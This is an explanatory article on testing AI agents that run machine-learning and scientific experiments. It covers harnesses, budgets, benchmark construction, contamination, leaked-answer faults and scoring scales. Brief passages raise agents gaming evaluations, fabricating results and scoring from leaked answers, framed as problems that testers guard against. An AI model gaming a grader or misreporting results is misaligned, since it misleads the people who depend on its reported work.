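# Evaluating AI agents that write code to run scientific experiments

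## What a research agent does and what a test of one consists of

A research agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it as an experiment, reads the result and decides what to do next. The model is the same kind that answers questions in a chatbot, but the software around it lets it open files, run programs and see their output. AI companies and academic groups build these agents to take over part of the work of research, and test them to find out which parts they can do.

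Most of the tests come from machine learning, the field in which programs learn a task from examples. *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) uses machine learning because the experiments are fairly short, run entirely on a computer and end in a clear number, such as the share of pictures a program labels correctly. Other tests come from the natural sciences. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics.

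### The loop, step by step

In an invented example, a tester asks an agent whether a new loss function improves an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal. The loss function is the formula that turns the classifier's errors on labelled photographs into one number, and training adjusts the classifier to make that number smaller. The agent gets a folder with the photographs and a script that trains the classifier to 91.0 percent accuracy using the standard loss function. One training run takes 50 minutes, and the agent has 12 hours.

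The agent starts by reading the task and the files. It plans to train once with the old loss function, to check that it gets 91.0 percent, then train with the new one and compare. The check succeeds. The agent writes the code for the new formula, about twenty lines, and runs it. After two minutes the program stops with an error message, because the labels are in the wrong format for the formula. The agent reads the message, corrects the line and starts again. That is one debugging attempt, and it took two minutes. A mistake in the lines that save the result would have taken 50 minutes to show up, because they run at the end.

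The corrected run finishes at 90.2 percent, worse than before, so the agent has to revise. The new loss function may not help, or it may need a smaller learning rate (the size of the adjustments that training makes). The agent halves the rate, waits another 50 minutes and gets 91.6 percent. It could now submit and answer yes. A careful researcher would hold back, because the old loss function was never tried with a second learning rate, and two trainings of the same script can differ by a few tenths of a point by chance. The agent has time for at most eleven more training runs. Once it submits its script, the trained classifier and a written answer, the run is over.

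*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes one turn of this loop in symbols. At turn *t* the agent forms a hypothesis *h<sub>t</sub>*, expresses it as a code change *m<sub>t</sub>* and applies the change to the previous turn's code to get *C<sub>t</sub>* = *C<sub>t−1</sub>* ⊕ *m<sub>t</sub>*. After *T* turns there are *T* versions of the code.

A very simple version of the loop became widely known in March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a system called autoresearch. The agent changes the training code of a small language model, trains the model for a fixed time, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats (Karpathy, 2026). *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. The same 20 changes made training a somewhat larger model 11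 percent faster. An agent that runs 50-minute experiments one at a time finishes only 57 in two days, so it has to choose them more carefully.

### Backbone, harness and budget

An agent consists of a language model, called the backbone, and the software around it, called the harness or, in many papers, the scaffold. The backbone only produces text. To run a script, it writes a request that the harness carries out.

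*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) divides the harness's work into six jobs. The harness turns raw output into something the backbone can read. It chooses which instructions, notes and past steps go into the next prompt, and it controls retries and stopping. It also executes actions, stores notes and files between steps, and enforces permissions and budgets. Any of these jobs can determine whether a run succeeds. For example, fifty minutes of training may print thousands of lines, and if the harness passes on only the last hundred, a warning near the top never reaches the backbone.

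Sources differ on whether the harness includes the environment. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the agent's code runs, as part of the harness, while *When Agents Fail* excludes the environment. The second usage suits comparisons better, because all the agents in a comparison should face the same environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that hands out tasks, records runs and grades them. Here "harness" always means the software that belongs to the agent.

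An agent's score depends on both its backbone and its harness. In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang and colleagues ran four models in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In Claude Code, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 46.97 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.12. In Codex, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher, with 37.59 points to GLM-5.3-Flash's 32.85. Of the other two models, one did better in Claude Code and the other in Codex, each by about six points, though chance may account for some of that. The harness also affects scores on software tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a 2026 position paper, cites a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 reached 45.9 percent in a standardized harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as meaningful progress between models.

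The budget matters as well. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) varied the model, the harness and the time allowed. Its agents had to improve on the published results of 48 machine-learning papers, and a run succeeded if it beat the paper's figure. In a standard harness, with six hours per run, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 24.5 percent of runs and GPT-5 in 9.4 percent. In a harness the team designed, which explores several solutions and backtracks from poor ones, the figures were 30.2 and 33.9 percent. With twelve hours in that harness, Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 19.8 percent and GPT-5 rose to 49.0 percent. The twelve-hour figures are noisier because they rest on two runs per task instead of four. Still, GPT-5's success rate ranged from 9 to 49 percent depending on the harness and time limit, so a reader needs to know both to interpret its score.

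More time helps most where the agent can learn something only by trying it. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), the agent writes tasks that must be the right difficulty for another model, and it can find out a draft's difficulty only by running that model on it. An agent built on Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes, on the same 24 assignments and under the same scoring rules.

### The parts of a test

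Seven parts make up a test of a research agent. The table sets them out for the invented example and for a real benchmark.

| Part | Image-classifier example | Moukpe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task: the instruction and what counts as success | Find out whether the new loss function improves the classifier | Improve on a paper's published result |
| Starting files | Training script, 50,000 labelled photographs | The paper, its code and its dataset |
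| Sandbox: the closed-off environment for the agent's code | A container with one graphics processor (GPU) and no internet | A container with one H100 GPU |
| Budget | 12 hours | 6 or 12 hours, 100 million tokens (pieces of text) |
| Grader: whatever turns the run into a score | A program that measures the classifier on 10,000 hidden photographs, and a person who reads the answer | A scoring script, with checks for fabricated results |
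| Baseline: the result to compare with | The old loss function, 91.0 percent | The figure in the paper |
| Repeated runs | Five | Four of 6 hours or two of 12 |

Tests differ in how much of the solution their starting files reveal. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a research question, an outline of the method and the code of a published study, minus the scripts that contain the answer. Zou and colleagues supply a complete working codebase, suggest which files to change, and lock the parts that compute the score.

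A budget usually has more than one limit. *TasteVal* (2026) allows 40 hours of GPU time within 120 hours of elapsed time, so the agent has time to think between experiments but cannot run the GPU throughout. In *RSIGym* (2026), every paid operation reports its cost, the agent can check its balance at any time, and a training run stops partway if the money runs out.

In grading, Anthropic separates the transcript, a record of everything that happened during a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent may report 93 percent accuracy in its last message, but the outcome is the accuracy of the classifier it saved. Testers repeat runs because the same agent acts differently each time it is given the same task, and training a machine learning model also involves chance.

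### Training, validation and test data

The tester in the example divides 60,000 labelled photographs into three sets. The classifier learns from 40,000 of them, the training data. It can memorize these photographs, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its quality. The agent therefore measures each version on another 10,000, the validation data, and uses the results to choose between loss functions and learning rates. All the accuracies mentioned so far are validation accuracies. The last 10,000 photographs are the held-out test data, which the agent can't read or use to measure its classifiers. The grader uses them once, to test the version the agent submits.

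The validation score can't serve as the final score, because the agent picked the version that scored highest, and some of that lead is luck. Suppose the agent tries fourteen versions, each with a true accuracy of 91 percent. On 10,000 photographs, the standard error of each measurement is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 10,000), or 0.29 percentage points. If the fourteen measurements were independent, the highest would on average be 1.7 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 91.5 percent. With only 1,000 validation photographs, it would be about 92.5 percent. In practice the inflation is smaller, because every version is tested on the same photographs and their measurement errors are partly shared.

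The same thing happens to test data if an agent can submit repeatedly and see its score each time. The agent then chooses among its submissions by test score, so the held-out set becomes a second validation set.

### History: 2023 and 2024

MLAgentBench, from a group at Stanford, was the first well-known test of agents that run their own machine-learning experiments. The October 2023 version listed 15 tasks, and the published version (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) has 13. One task, like the example above, is to improve a simple image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The agent could read and edit files, run Python scripts and declare itself finished. In the 2023 experiments, Huang and colleagues allowed 50 actions per run for agents using Claude 1 and 30 for those using GPT-4, which cost more. A run succeeded if it beat the baseline by more than 10 percent.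 GPT-4 succeeded in almost 90 percent of runs on one established dataset and in none on BabyLM, a research problem about training language models on little text. The best agent in the 2024 paper, which used Claude 3 Opus, had an average success rate of 37.5 percent.

*The AI Scientist*, released in August 2024, was meant to automate a whole research paper. It generated an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiments, plotted the results and wrote them up, for less than $15 per paper, in three areas of machine learning. An automated reviewer built by the same team rated some of the papers above the acceptance threshold of a leading conference, which is a weaker test than review by people. Grading a whole paper is also harder than grading a classifier, because a paper has no single number, like accuracy, that a program can check.

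Scores from those years no longer describe current agents, because backbones, harnesses and budgets have all changed. These scores include the first results on *MLE-bench*, a set of 75 data-science competitions in which the best agent reached medal level 16.9 percent of the time. Changing the backbone alone can have a large effect. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the same software-repair harness scored 49.0 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2 percent with Claude Opus 4, and newer models have since replaced both. Budgets have grown from a few dozen actions to several days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), one agent still had 110 hours left after its first 14 hours. Both agents in that study finished with more than half of their money for model calls unspent, which is rarely a problem in runs that end after 30 actions.

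### What a tester has to decide

1. Which tasks to set, and how to keep the agent from remembering or looking up the answers.
2. How to turn a run into a score, and how to prevent evaluation gaming, in which an agent raises its score by a route that does not do what the task was meant to measure.
3. How much time and computing to allow. If a training run takes 50 minutes, a two-hour limit leaves room for two, and the test then mostly measures whether the agent's code works the first time.
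4. How many debugging attempts to permit, and how much of the work the harness may do.
5. What to compare the result with. The untouched script is the easiest choice. An automatic search over learning rates, given the same 12 hours, is a harder one to beat.
6. How many times to repeat each run, and how to report the differences between runs.
7. How to grade research whose result is an argument or a whole paper.
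8. What to add when the experiment runs on laboratory instruments, where a failed attempt can use up material or damage equipment.

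## Choosing and preparing the tasks

Testers usually build tasks from completed research because they then know what a good result looks like. The agent may have to repeat the research, carry out one piece of it, or improve on it. These tasks differ so much in difficulty that a score of 20 percent on one test can be a greater achievement than 80 percent on another.

### Rerunning and rebuilding published work

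The least demanding task is to rerun a study whose code is public. In Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard*, the agent gets the code behind a published paper. It must install the code's dependencies, run it, and use the output and figures to answer questions about the results. An agent that succeeds can get someone else's code to work and understand the output. However, it hasn't designed an experiment, and the rerun will repeat any mistakes in the original code.

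Rebuilding is harder, because the agent has to write the code itself. *Read Paper Write Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer et al., 2026) tested this on 48 social science papers. The system first extracts a structured description of the methods from each paper. The agent writes new code from that description, without access to the paper, its results or the original code. A program then compares the agent's tables with the published ones cell by cell. Across four models and four harnesses, the agents largely recovered the published results, though performance varied a lot between models, harnesses and papers.

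When a number did not match, Kohler and colleagues traced the difference to its cause. Some mismatches came from the agent's errors. Others came from papers that left out something the agent needed, such as the cutoff for excluding outliers. A tester who skips this step will blame the agent for both. The team also used only papers that people had already reproduced, which removes another source of unfair failures. The results therefore apply to unusually reproducible papers, and an agent would probably do worse on a random paper from a journal.

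Some fields suit replication tasks better than others. Most astrophysicists, for example, do their daily work entirely on computers and commonly publish the full datasets behind their papers, so a tester can put a whole study into a sandbox. In any field, the paper supplies the question and the method, so a successful replication shows that the agent can follow a research plan but not whether it could have made one.

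### Doing pieces of scientific work

Other tests use tasks that scientists do between having a question and publishing an answer, such as analysing a dataset, running a simulation or fixing a program. ScienceAgentBench, an early test of this kind, takes its data-analysis tasks from published papers. Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford, instead uses workflows that scientists contribute from their own research. Its first release has 70 tasks from the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. The best agent on its 2026 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 30 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex came next with 22.4 percent.

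Scores are similarly low in Su and colleagues' *FrontierChallenge* (2026), whose tasks include quantum chemistry, materials and electrochemistry. The best of twelve models, tried in three harnesses, completed 20 of 97 tasks. Each task requires several files, and an agent completes it only if every file is right. This rule lowers scores sharply. For example, an agent with an independent 75 percent chance of getting each of five files right would complete the task only 24 percent of the time. The rule makes sense if a scientist needs all the files, but an agent with a low score may still get most of them right.

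Agents do much better when they start from a working program, because they can compare each change with a version that runs and go back to it if the change fails. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. The agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working program, and hidden tests then measured the result. Part of the difference between 86 and 30 percent may come from the newer model. The 86 percent is much weaker evidence about writing scientific code from scratch than about improving it.

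### Improving a metric

Data-science competitions give testers a large supply of tasks with clear scores. Kaggle, a website that hosts them, gives competitors a dataset and a metric, and ranks them by how well their models predict answers that only the organisers hold. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* started with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. It excluded community-organised competitions, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and OpenAI screened the remaining 586 by hand. OpenAI also rejected competitions if it could not replicate the grading or divide the data sensibly into training and test sets. This left 75 competitions, plus seven more set aside for people to develop their agents on.

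Kaggle often keeps the test data secret even after a competition ends. In those cases the team split the public training data, usually holding back 10 percent as a new test set. An agent therefore faces a slightly different test from the one the human competitors faced. To check that the two tests were comparable, the team scored the competition's example submission on both.

The team then ranks the agent's score on the original competition's final leaderboard and awards a medal if it places high enough under Kaggle's rules. Bronze requires a top 10 percent finish in competitions with at least 1,000 teams, but only a top 40 percent finish in those with fewer than 250. The main result is the share of attempts that earn any medal. The team also sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. It put 22 under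 two hours, 38 between two and ten, and 15 above ten.

On the current *MLE-bench* leaderboard, the best agent of 2024 earned medals in 16.9 percent of attempts. In February 2026, Disarray, a system that combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, earned them in 77.8 percent. Its rate was 91 percent in the easiest group of tasks and 71 percent in the hardest.

A medal shows that an agent can build a good predictive model when someone else has stated the problem, cleaned the data and chosen the metric. The OpenAI team points out that in real AI research, working out the data and the metric is often part of the problem. Some competitions are also years old, so the agent can use methods the human competitors did not have.

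In a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems from the company Synthetic Sciences, agents had to develop their own experiments and evaluation metrics. They had 12 hours and access to H100 GPUs. All five models fell short of the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

### Replacing a contribution: ResearchGym

A tester can also remove the new method from a paper's code and ask the agent to devise a replacement. The task has a clear metric, as in a competition, but the agent has to come up with the published idea or a different one that works as well.

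Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan describe in unusual detail how they prepared the tasks for *ResearchGym*, a benchmark they released in February 2026.

1. They collected 1,387 papers that four leading AI conferences had singled out for attention in 2025. They chose recent papers so that the models they planned to test would probably not have read them.
2. GPT-5 read each paper and filled in a card with facts such as whether the code was public, how much GPU memory the experiments needed and whether the evaluation was objective. The team checked 100 of the cards by hand.
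3. Using the cards, they discarded surveys, theoretical papers, papers without public code or data, and experiments that needed more than 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. That left 90 papers.
4. They read the 90 and chose five. Each had to allow objective grading, leave room for new algorithms and have experiments that finish in a reasonable time. Three other papers served for tuning the team's own agent.
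5. They deleted the authors' method from each paper's code, and kept the datasets, the evaluation scripts and the older methods that the authors had compared themselves with. These older methods are the baselines.
6. They put the deleted method back to see whether the published scores returned. The scores did, with small deviations.
7. People checked that the remaining code ran and that it contained no hint of the deleted method.
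8. They wrote a task description with the goal, the constraints and a results table, in which the row for the agent's method is blank. They also divided the five tasks into 39 sub-tasks, mostly different datasets or settings, and marked one in each task as the most important.

Putting the method back takes little work compared with the rest of the preparation, and it catches faults that would otherwise look like failures by the agent. For example, if a newer version of some library lowered every accuracy by two points, nobody could reach the published figure. If the restored method still gets its published score, the tester knows the target can be reached with these files on this hardware.

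The filters also determine what kind of research the benchmark covers. The five selected papers are 0.4 percent of the original pool, and all of them have a numerical metric and experiments that run on one modest GPU. The filters excluded any paper whose contribution was an argument or an experiment on a thousand GPUs. The selected papers cover continual learning (teaching a model new categories without making it forget the old ones), reinforcement learning, text processing for materials science, matching pictures with captions, and explaining predictions about time series.

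In the main experiment, an agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model calls per run. It beat the strongest supplied baseline on the main sub-task in 1 of 15 runs. On average it completed 26.5 percent of the sub-tasks, but a sub-task counted as completed if the agent produced any valid result, however poor. In continual learning, for example, its best run reached 80.4 percent accuracy, while a baseline already in its files reached 86.8 percent.

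The one success came on the time-series task, in a run that beat the baseline by 11.5 percent and also beat the method the team had withheld. Both comparisons average two versions of the paper's metric. The agent scored higher than the baseline on one version (0.589 against 0.448) but lower on the other (0.525 against 0.573).

To find out whether the agent lacked ideas or skill, Garikaparthi and colleagues ran it again with a short description of the withheld method's main idea. It still fell short of the baselines. In the reinforcement-learning task, its plan described the idea correctly, but the code meant to generate extra training data never produced any. At least for this agent, carrying out an experiment was a bigger obstacle than thinking of one. The agent's ideas were also narrow. In more than 20 runs on continual learning, it proposed variations on a single recipe under different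 names.

### Replacing a contribution: FrontierCS 2

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) extended this kind of task beyond machine learning. Its 48 tasks come from 13 areas of computer science, including databases, cryptography and robotics. Nearly all start from a paper's released code, although some share a source and one is an original code-breaking challenge. The agent has to beat the deleted code itself, whereas ResearchGym's agent has to beat older methods. The team contrasts this with PaperBench, in which a grader checks an agent's replication of a paper against a rubric listing what the replication should contain.

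One task uses SVG-EAR, a method that speeds up video generation by computing some of the work exactly and estimating the rest. The team deleted the code that chooses what to compute exactly and the code that estimates the rest. The remaining program still calls the deleted functions by name, so the agent has to write them, editing only the files that held them. To pass, the agent's version must take at most 0.96 times as long as the original and keep three measures of image quality within narrow bands around the original's values.

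The agent has five hours and no internet access. It can submit a patch (a set of code changes) at any time, and a separate program, the judge, returns a score on a development set. The agent then chooses one final patch, which the judge runs on hidden cases such as new random seeds, queries or graphs. The run passes only if the patch meets the threshold on every metric in every hidden case. Some thresholds, such as the image-quality bands, allow a slightly worse result than the authors' code achieves, although Mang and colleagues describe a pass as beating that code.

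*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gave the standings in early December, when the leaderboard covered 20 models. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, passed 28 of its 48 runs (58 percent). Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had 26 passes each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 24 and GPT-6 Astra had 22. No other model had more than 11. There were 16 tasks that none of the 12 agents passed. In the October experiments each agent had one run per task, and at that sample size a lead of two passes could easily be due to chance.

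Agents can pass the same task with very different results. In one task, the agent has to make private information retrieval more efficient. This technique lets a client read a database entry without the server learning which entry it was. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a long list of values in each of the server's replies with two checksums, which shrank lookups by 27 percent. Other agents passed with much smaller reductions. Mang and colleagues noticed the checksum idea only when they read the patches, because neither the pass nor the task's numerical score made it stand out.

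Some passing solutions also have drawbacks that the task does not measure. In another task, Opus 5.5 redesigned a circuit that chooses which packet a network switch sends next. Its design was the fastest on the largest test, but it was also one of the largest circuits, and it can't handle as many priority levels as the original was built for. A network engineer might well prefer Gemini 4 Argon's version, which also passed and stayed close to the original size.

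### Why the two tests give such different pictures

ResearchGym suggests that agents almost never improve on published research, but FrontierCS 2 suggests that the best agent does so more than half the time. The two tests differ in several ways.

| | ResearchGym | FrontierCS 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | October 2026 |
| Tasks | 5, in machine learning | 48, in 13 areas of computer science |
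| Agent behind the headline figure | GPT-5 in the team's own harness | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code |
| Limits on a run | 12 hours, $10 of model calls | 5 hours |
| Internet | Filtered search | None |
| Result to beat | The strongest older method | The authors' own code |
| What counts as success | A higher average on the main sub-task | Every metric in every hidden case |
| Result | 1 of 15 runs | 28 of 48 runs |

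FrontierCS 2 has a higher pass rate than ResearchGym even though it defines success more strictly, so the definition can't explain the difference. ResearchGym's only successful run did worse than the baseline on one version of the metric, so under a rule that counts every metric, the agent would probably have had no successes.

Newer models explain a good part of the difference. Every model on FrontierCS 2 gets the same tasks, and on the December leaderboard the best model passes 28 of them, while three quarters of the models pass 11 or fewer. But a few months of progress did not make agents reliable. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex, with twice the time and money, and found much the same gap between occasional strong results and unreliable ones.

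Results from later in 2026 suggest that agents can now manage machine-learning tasks like ResearchGym's. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested their agent on 107 problems from recent papers at leading venues. It beat the best published result on 86 of them, or 80 percent, compared with 1 in 15 in ResearchGym. The researchers, from Google, were testing their own system, and its harness and budget differ from ResearchGym's, but the gap is still large.

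The choice of tasks probably matters too. Many FrontierCS 2 tasks reward a program for being faster or smaller, which an agent can often measure quickly, while several ResearchGym tasks require the agent to train a model before it can measure anything. The two benchmarks also differ in how much they reveal about the original solution. In FrontierCS 2's SVG-EAR task, the agent can see the names of the deleted functions and where the program calls them, so it can tell where its new code belongs and something about how the original code was organised. ResearchGym tried to remove all such hints.

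It would be hard to separate these explanations by running Opus 5.5 on ResearchGym's five tasks, because the five papers behind the tasks appeared in 2025 and a model released in the autumn of 2026 was probably trained on them.

### Contamination

A task is contaminated for a particular model if the model's training data contained the answer or something that gives it away. The model may then score well by recalling the answer, and its score will not predict how well it does on new problems. Tasks made from published work are especially likely to be contaminated, because their solutions are public.

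The *MLE-bench* team looked for contamination in two ways. It first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. A language model assigns a probability to every token in a text, given the tokens before it, and tends to assign higher probabilities to text it was trained on. For a document with tokens *w<sub>1</sub>* to *w<sub>n</sub>*, the familiarity is the average of these probabilities:

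familiarity = (1/*n*) Σ *p*(*w<sub>i</sub>* | *w<sub>1</sub>*, …, *w<sub>i−1</sub>*)

The team applied this to each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, where winners typically explain what they did. Familiarity did not correlate with the agent's scores. The team then rewrote all 75 task descriptions to remove the competition's name and any mention of Kaggle. If the agent had been recognising competitions and reciting solutions, its score should have dropped. The agent earned medals in 8.4 percent of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5 percent with the originals.

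These results are reassuring about GPT-4o, but we can infer little from them about the models of 2026, and the team gave no guarantee for later models. The rewriting also left the data files unchanged, so a model could still have recognised a competition from memorised data. This is plausible because, in early experiments, GPT-4's base model saw the first few rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic passenger dataset and reproduced several more rows.

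Rules can block the crudest uses of memory. MLE-bench requires the agent's predictions to come from a model it trained, not from answers it remembers. It also disqualifies code more than 60 percent similar to any of 50 leading public solutions. But an agent that remembers only which type of model won and writes new code for it breaks neither rule and still has a large advantage.

An agent can also find the answer during the run. *MLE-bench* forbids looking at solutions online, but some agents search the web or use a library of advice collected from past competitions. That library may include the winners' advice on the competition being tested. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) found that developers who build such libraries typically do not report whether they left out the test competitions. The MLE-bench leaderboard has paused new submissions, partly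 because of concerns about the fairness of these practices. These concerns are also a reason to be careful with the high scores now on the leaderboard.

Testers have several ways to keep an agent from finding the answers during a run. *Assembling Insights* recommends ordering competitions by date or influence, so that an agent gets advice only from competitions that the test competition could not have affected. ResearchGym's agent could search the web, but only for pages from before October 2024, and the team blocked 160 addresses connected with the five papers. Mang and colleagues cut off internet access entirely, which is simpler and safer but removes a tool that human researchers use all the time.

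These steps don't help if the model has already learned the answer in training. Evaluators usually choose papers that appeared after the model's training data ends, but this works only until the next model comes out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes a task with this problem, which was to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not been trained on the human method, achieved 15 and 2 percent of its gain, respectively. Two newer models did better, but they had already learned of the method in training, so their scores partly measured recall rather than invention.

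Making the agent beat the published answer reduces the value of remembering it. An agent that reproduced SVG-EAR's code perfectly from memory would fail, because it would only match the published run time, and passing requires a time 4 percent shorter. The memory would still give it a good starting point. Mang and colleagues are also keeping more than 100 further tasks private. This stops developers from training on those tasks, but if the team builds them from published papers too, models may well have been trained on the papers.

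Unpublished research offers stronger protection. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* set agents two questions from research that was still unpublished, so models could not have learned the answers from a published paper. Such questions are scarce because researchers have to share their work before publishing it, and the protection ends once the paper is out.

Testers can also use studies that are known not to replicate, where other researchers repeated the study with new data and did not find the original result. An agent that relies on its memory of the paper instead of analysing the new data will report the published finding, which the new data do not support. The test also needs studies that did replicate, or an agent could score perfectly by always reporting that the finding did not hold. Researchers publish failed replications too, so a model may have memorised those results.

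### Broken tasks

A task can also be unsound because its folder contains the wrong files. The maintainers of MLE-bench have documented faults in four of its 75 competitions, and *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes the repairs.

Three of the four competitions had answers in the agent's files. In one on kidney tissue, the files contained the annotations the agent was supposed to produce for the test images. In one on locating smartphones, they included the phones' true paths. In a third, on recognising gestures, the recordings still contained the correct sequence of gestures. The files for the fourth, on the interactions between atoms in a molecule, left out the geometry of the test molecules, which agents need to make good predictions.

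Repairing the gesture competition meant rebuilding the archive one recording at a time, deleting the labels, and checking that no new file contained them. All four repairs changed only what the agent receives, so the hidden answers and the data split stayed the same.

Each competition counts for 1.3 percentage points of the total score, so the three leaks could raise an agent's score by at most 4 points, and the missing geometry could lower it by 1.3. These effects are small compared with the rise from 16.9 to 77.8 percent, but they could change the ranking of two agents with similar scores. An agent can benefit from such a leak without intending to cheat, because a file of labels in the task folder looks like ordinary training data.

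Near-perfect scores on a task that ought to be hard are a reason to check the task's files for leaked answers. A task that every agent fails also needs checking, because it may be impossible. In ResearchGym, the restored method shows that the baselines can be beaten. In FrontierCS 2, the deleted code shows only that the authors' own scores are attainable, and passing generally requires a better score. A stronger agent might pass some of the 16 tasks that no agent passed, but others may have thresholds that nobody can meet.

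## Scoring a run and keeping the score honest

The result of a run may be an image classifier's accuracy, a weather model's error in degrees, or an optimized program's running time in seconds. To average results over many tasks, testers first convert them to a common scale, and the choice of scale can make the same run look nearly perfect or only half successful. Whatever the scale, a score is valid only if the agent got its result by doing the task, which testers have to check separately.

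### Four ways to express a result

In the formulas below, *s* is the agent's result, *b* is the result of the untouched baseline, and *r* is the reference result, which comes from the published, human-made solution the tester built the task from. Suppose the baseline classifies 80 percent of the test photographs correctly, the agent's version 83 percent, and the published solution 86 percent.

| Scale | Formula | Untouched baseline (80) | Agent (83) | Reference (86) |
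|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative improvement | (*s* − *b*) / \|*b*\| | 0% | 3.75% | 7.5% |
| Ratio to the reference | *s* / *r* | 0.930 | 0.965 | 1 |
| Gap closed | (*s* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*) | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Rank among human entrants | entrants with a worse result / all entrants | depends on the field | depends on the field | depends on the field |

Of these measures, the ratio makes an agent look best. A score of 0.965 seems close to the human solution, but an agent that submits the starting files unchanged already gets 0.930. An average ratio of 0.95, reported alone, may therefore come from agents that achieved very little. The gap closed is zero for an agent that changes nothing, and here it shows that the agent got halfway to the human solution.

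Relative improvement depends on whether the tester counts successes or mistakes. Going from 80 to 83 percent accuracy is a relative improvement of 3.75 percent. The same change lowers the error rate from 20 to 17 percent, which is a relative improvement of 15 percent under the formula for metrics where lower is better, (*b* − *s*) / |*b*|. The gap closed is 50 percent with either metric, because the change covers 3 of the 6 points between baseline and reference.

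The gap closed becomes erratic when the baseline and the reference are close together. If the published solution had reached only 80.5 percent, the agent's 83 would close 600 percent of the gap, and an agent that fell to 79.5 would score −100 percent. One such task can dominate an average over twenty. The gap closed is also undefined if the agent starts from the best published solution, because the baseline and the reference are then the same number, though relative improvement still works in that case.

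Rank compares the agent directly with people and needs neither a baseline nor a reference. MLE-bench's medals are a form of rank with a pass mark. But rank depends on who entered and how close their scores are. In a contest with 1,200 entrants, half of them between 82.9 and 83.1 percent, a difference of 0.2 points moves the agent by 600 places, while in another contest it might not change the agent's rank at all.

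### What an average can hide

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, collectively called AGENT4SCI. They scored each run by relative improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, at 10.4 percent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9.6 percent.

Opus has the higher mean gain, but more than half of its total comes from two benchmarks, where it gained 64.4 and 46.4 percent. Sonnet has the higher median gain, at 5.9 percent compared with 5.6 percent for Opus. Sonnet also had the best result on 9 of the 20 benchmarks, and Opus on 6. Zhong and colleagues advise against using the averages to rank agents, partly because results also vary from run to run.

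The order of averaging can also change which agent scores better. On one of the 20 benchmarks, which has three tasks on the properties of chemical mixtures, Opus had a lower average error than OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 (1.388 against 1.506), but Codex had the higher average improvement (15.4 percent against 11.9). The two results differ because averaging raw errors gives most weight to the task with the largest numbers, while averaging percentages weights the three tasks equally.

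The baseline also has to be measured on the same test data as the agent's result. The public test set for a benchmark on terraced farmland lacks images from five countries that include the most difficult terrain. The published model scored 57.16 in its paper but 69.87 when Zhong and colleagues ran it on the images they had. Opus scored 73.41 on those images, a gain of 5.1 percent over the rerun baseline. The gain would have looked like 28 percent against the score in the paper, mostly because of the missing countries.

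Finally, a tester needs a rule for runs that end without a usable result. Zhong and colleagues repeated the whole run until the agent saved a model they could test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on the first attempt on only 13 of the 20 benchmarks, and it needed five attempts on one. The team acknowledges that repeating runs probably inflates Gemini's average improvement of 6.8 percent. Counting the other seven benchmarks as zero improvement would better reflect what someone would get from running each task once.

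### Scoring the parts of an experiment together

These scales work when a run ends in one number. An experiment also has a design, code and a conclusion, and an agent can get one right while the others are worthless. Kon and colleagues scored these parts separately and together in EXP-Bench, which has 461 tasks from 51 papers.

The team split the tasks into 12,737 items that a grader can mark one at a time. The design score is the share of design criteria the agent met, such as naming the right variables to change and to hold constant. The implementation score is the share of required components that its code contained. Execution records whether the code ran and produced the expected output, and the conclusion score measures how well the agent's answer matches the paper's. The two best agents both used the OpenHands harness.

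| Score, in percent | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 18.4 | 16.0 |
| Implementation | 20.3 | 35.0 |
| Execution | 15.0 | 33.2 |
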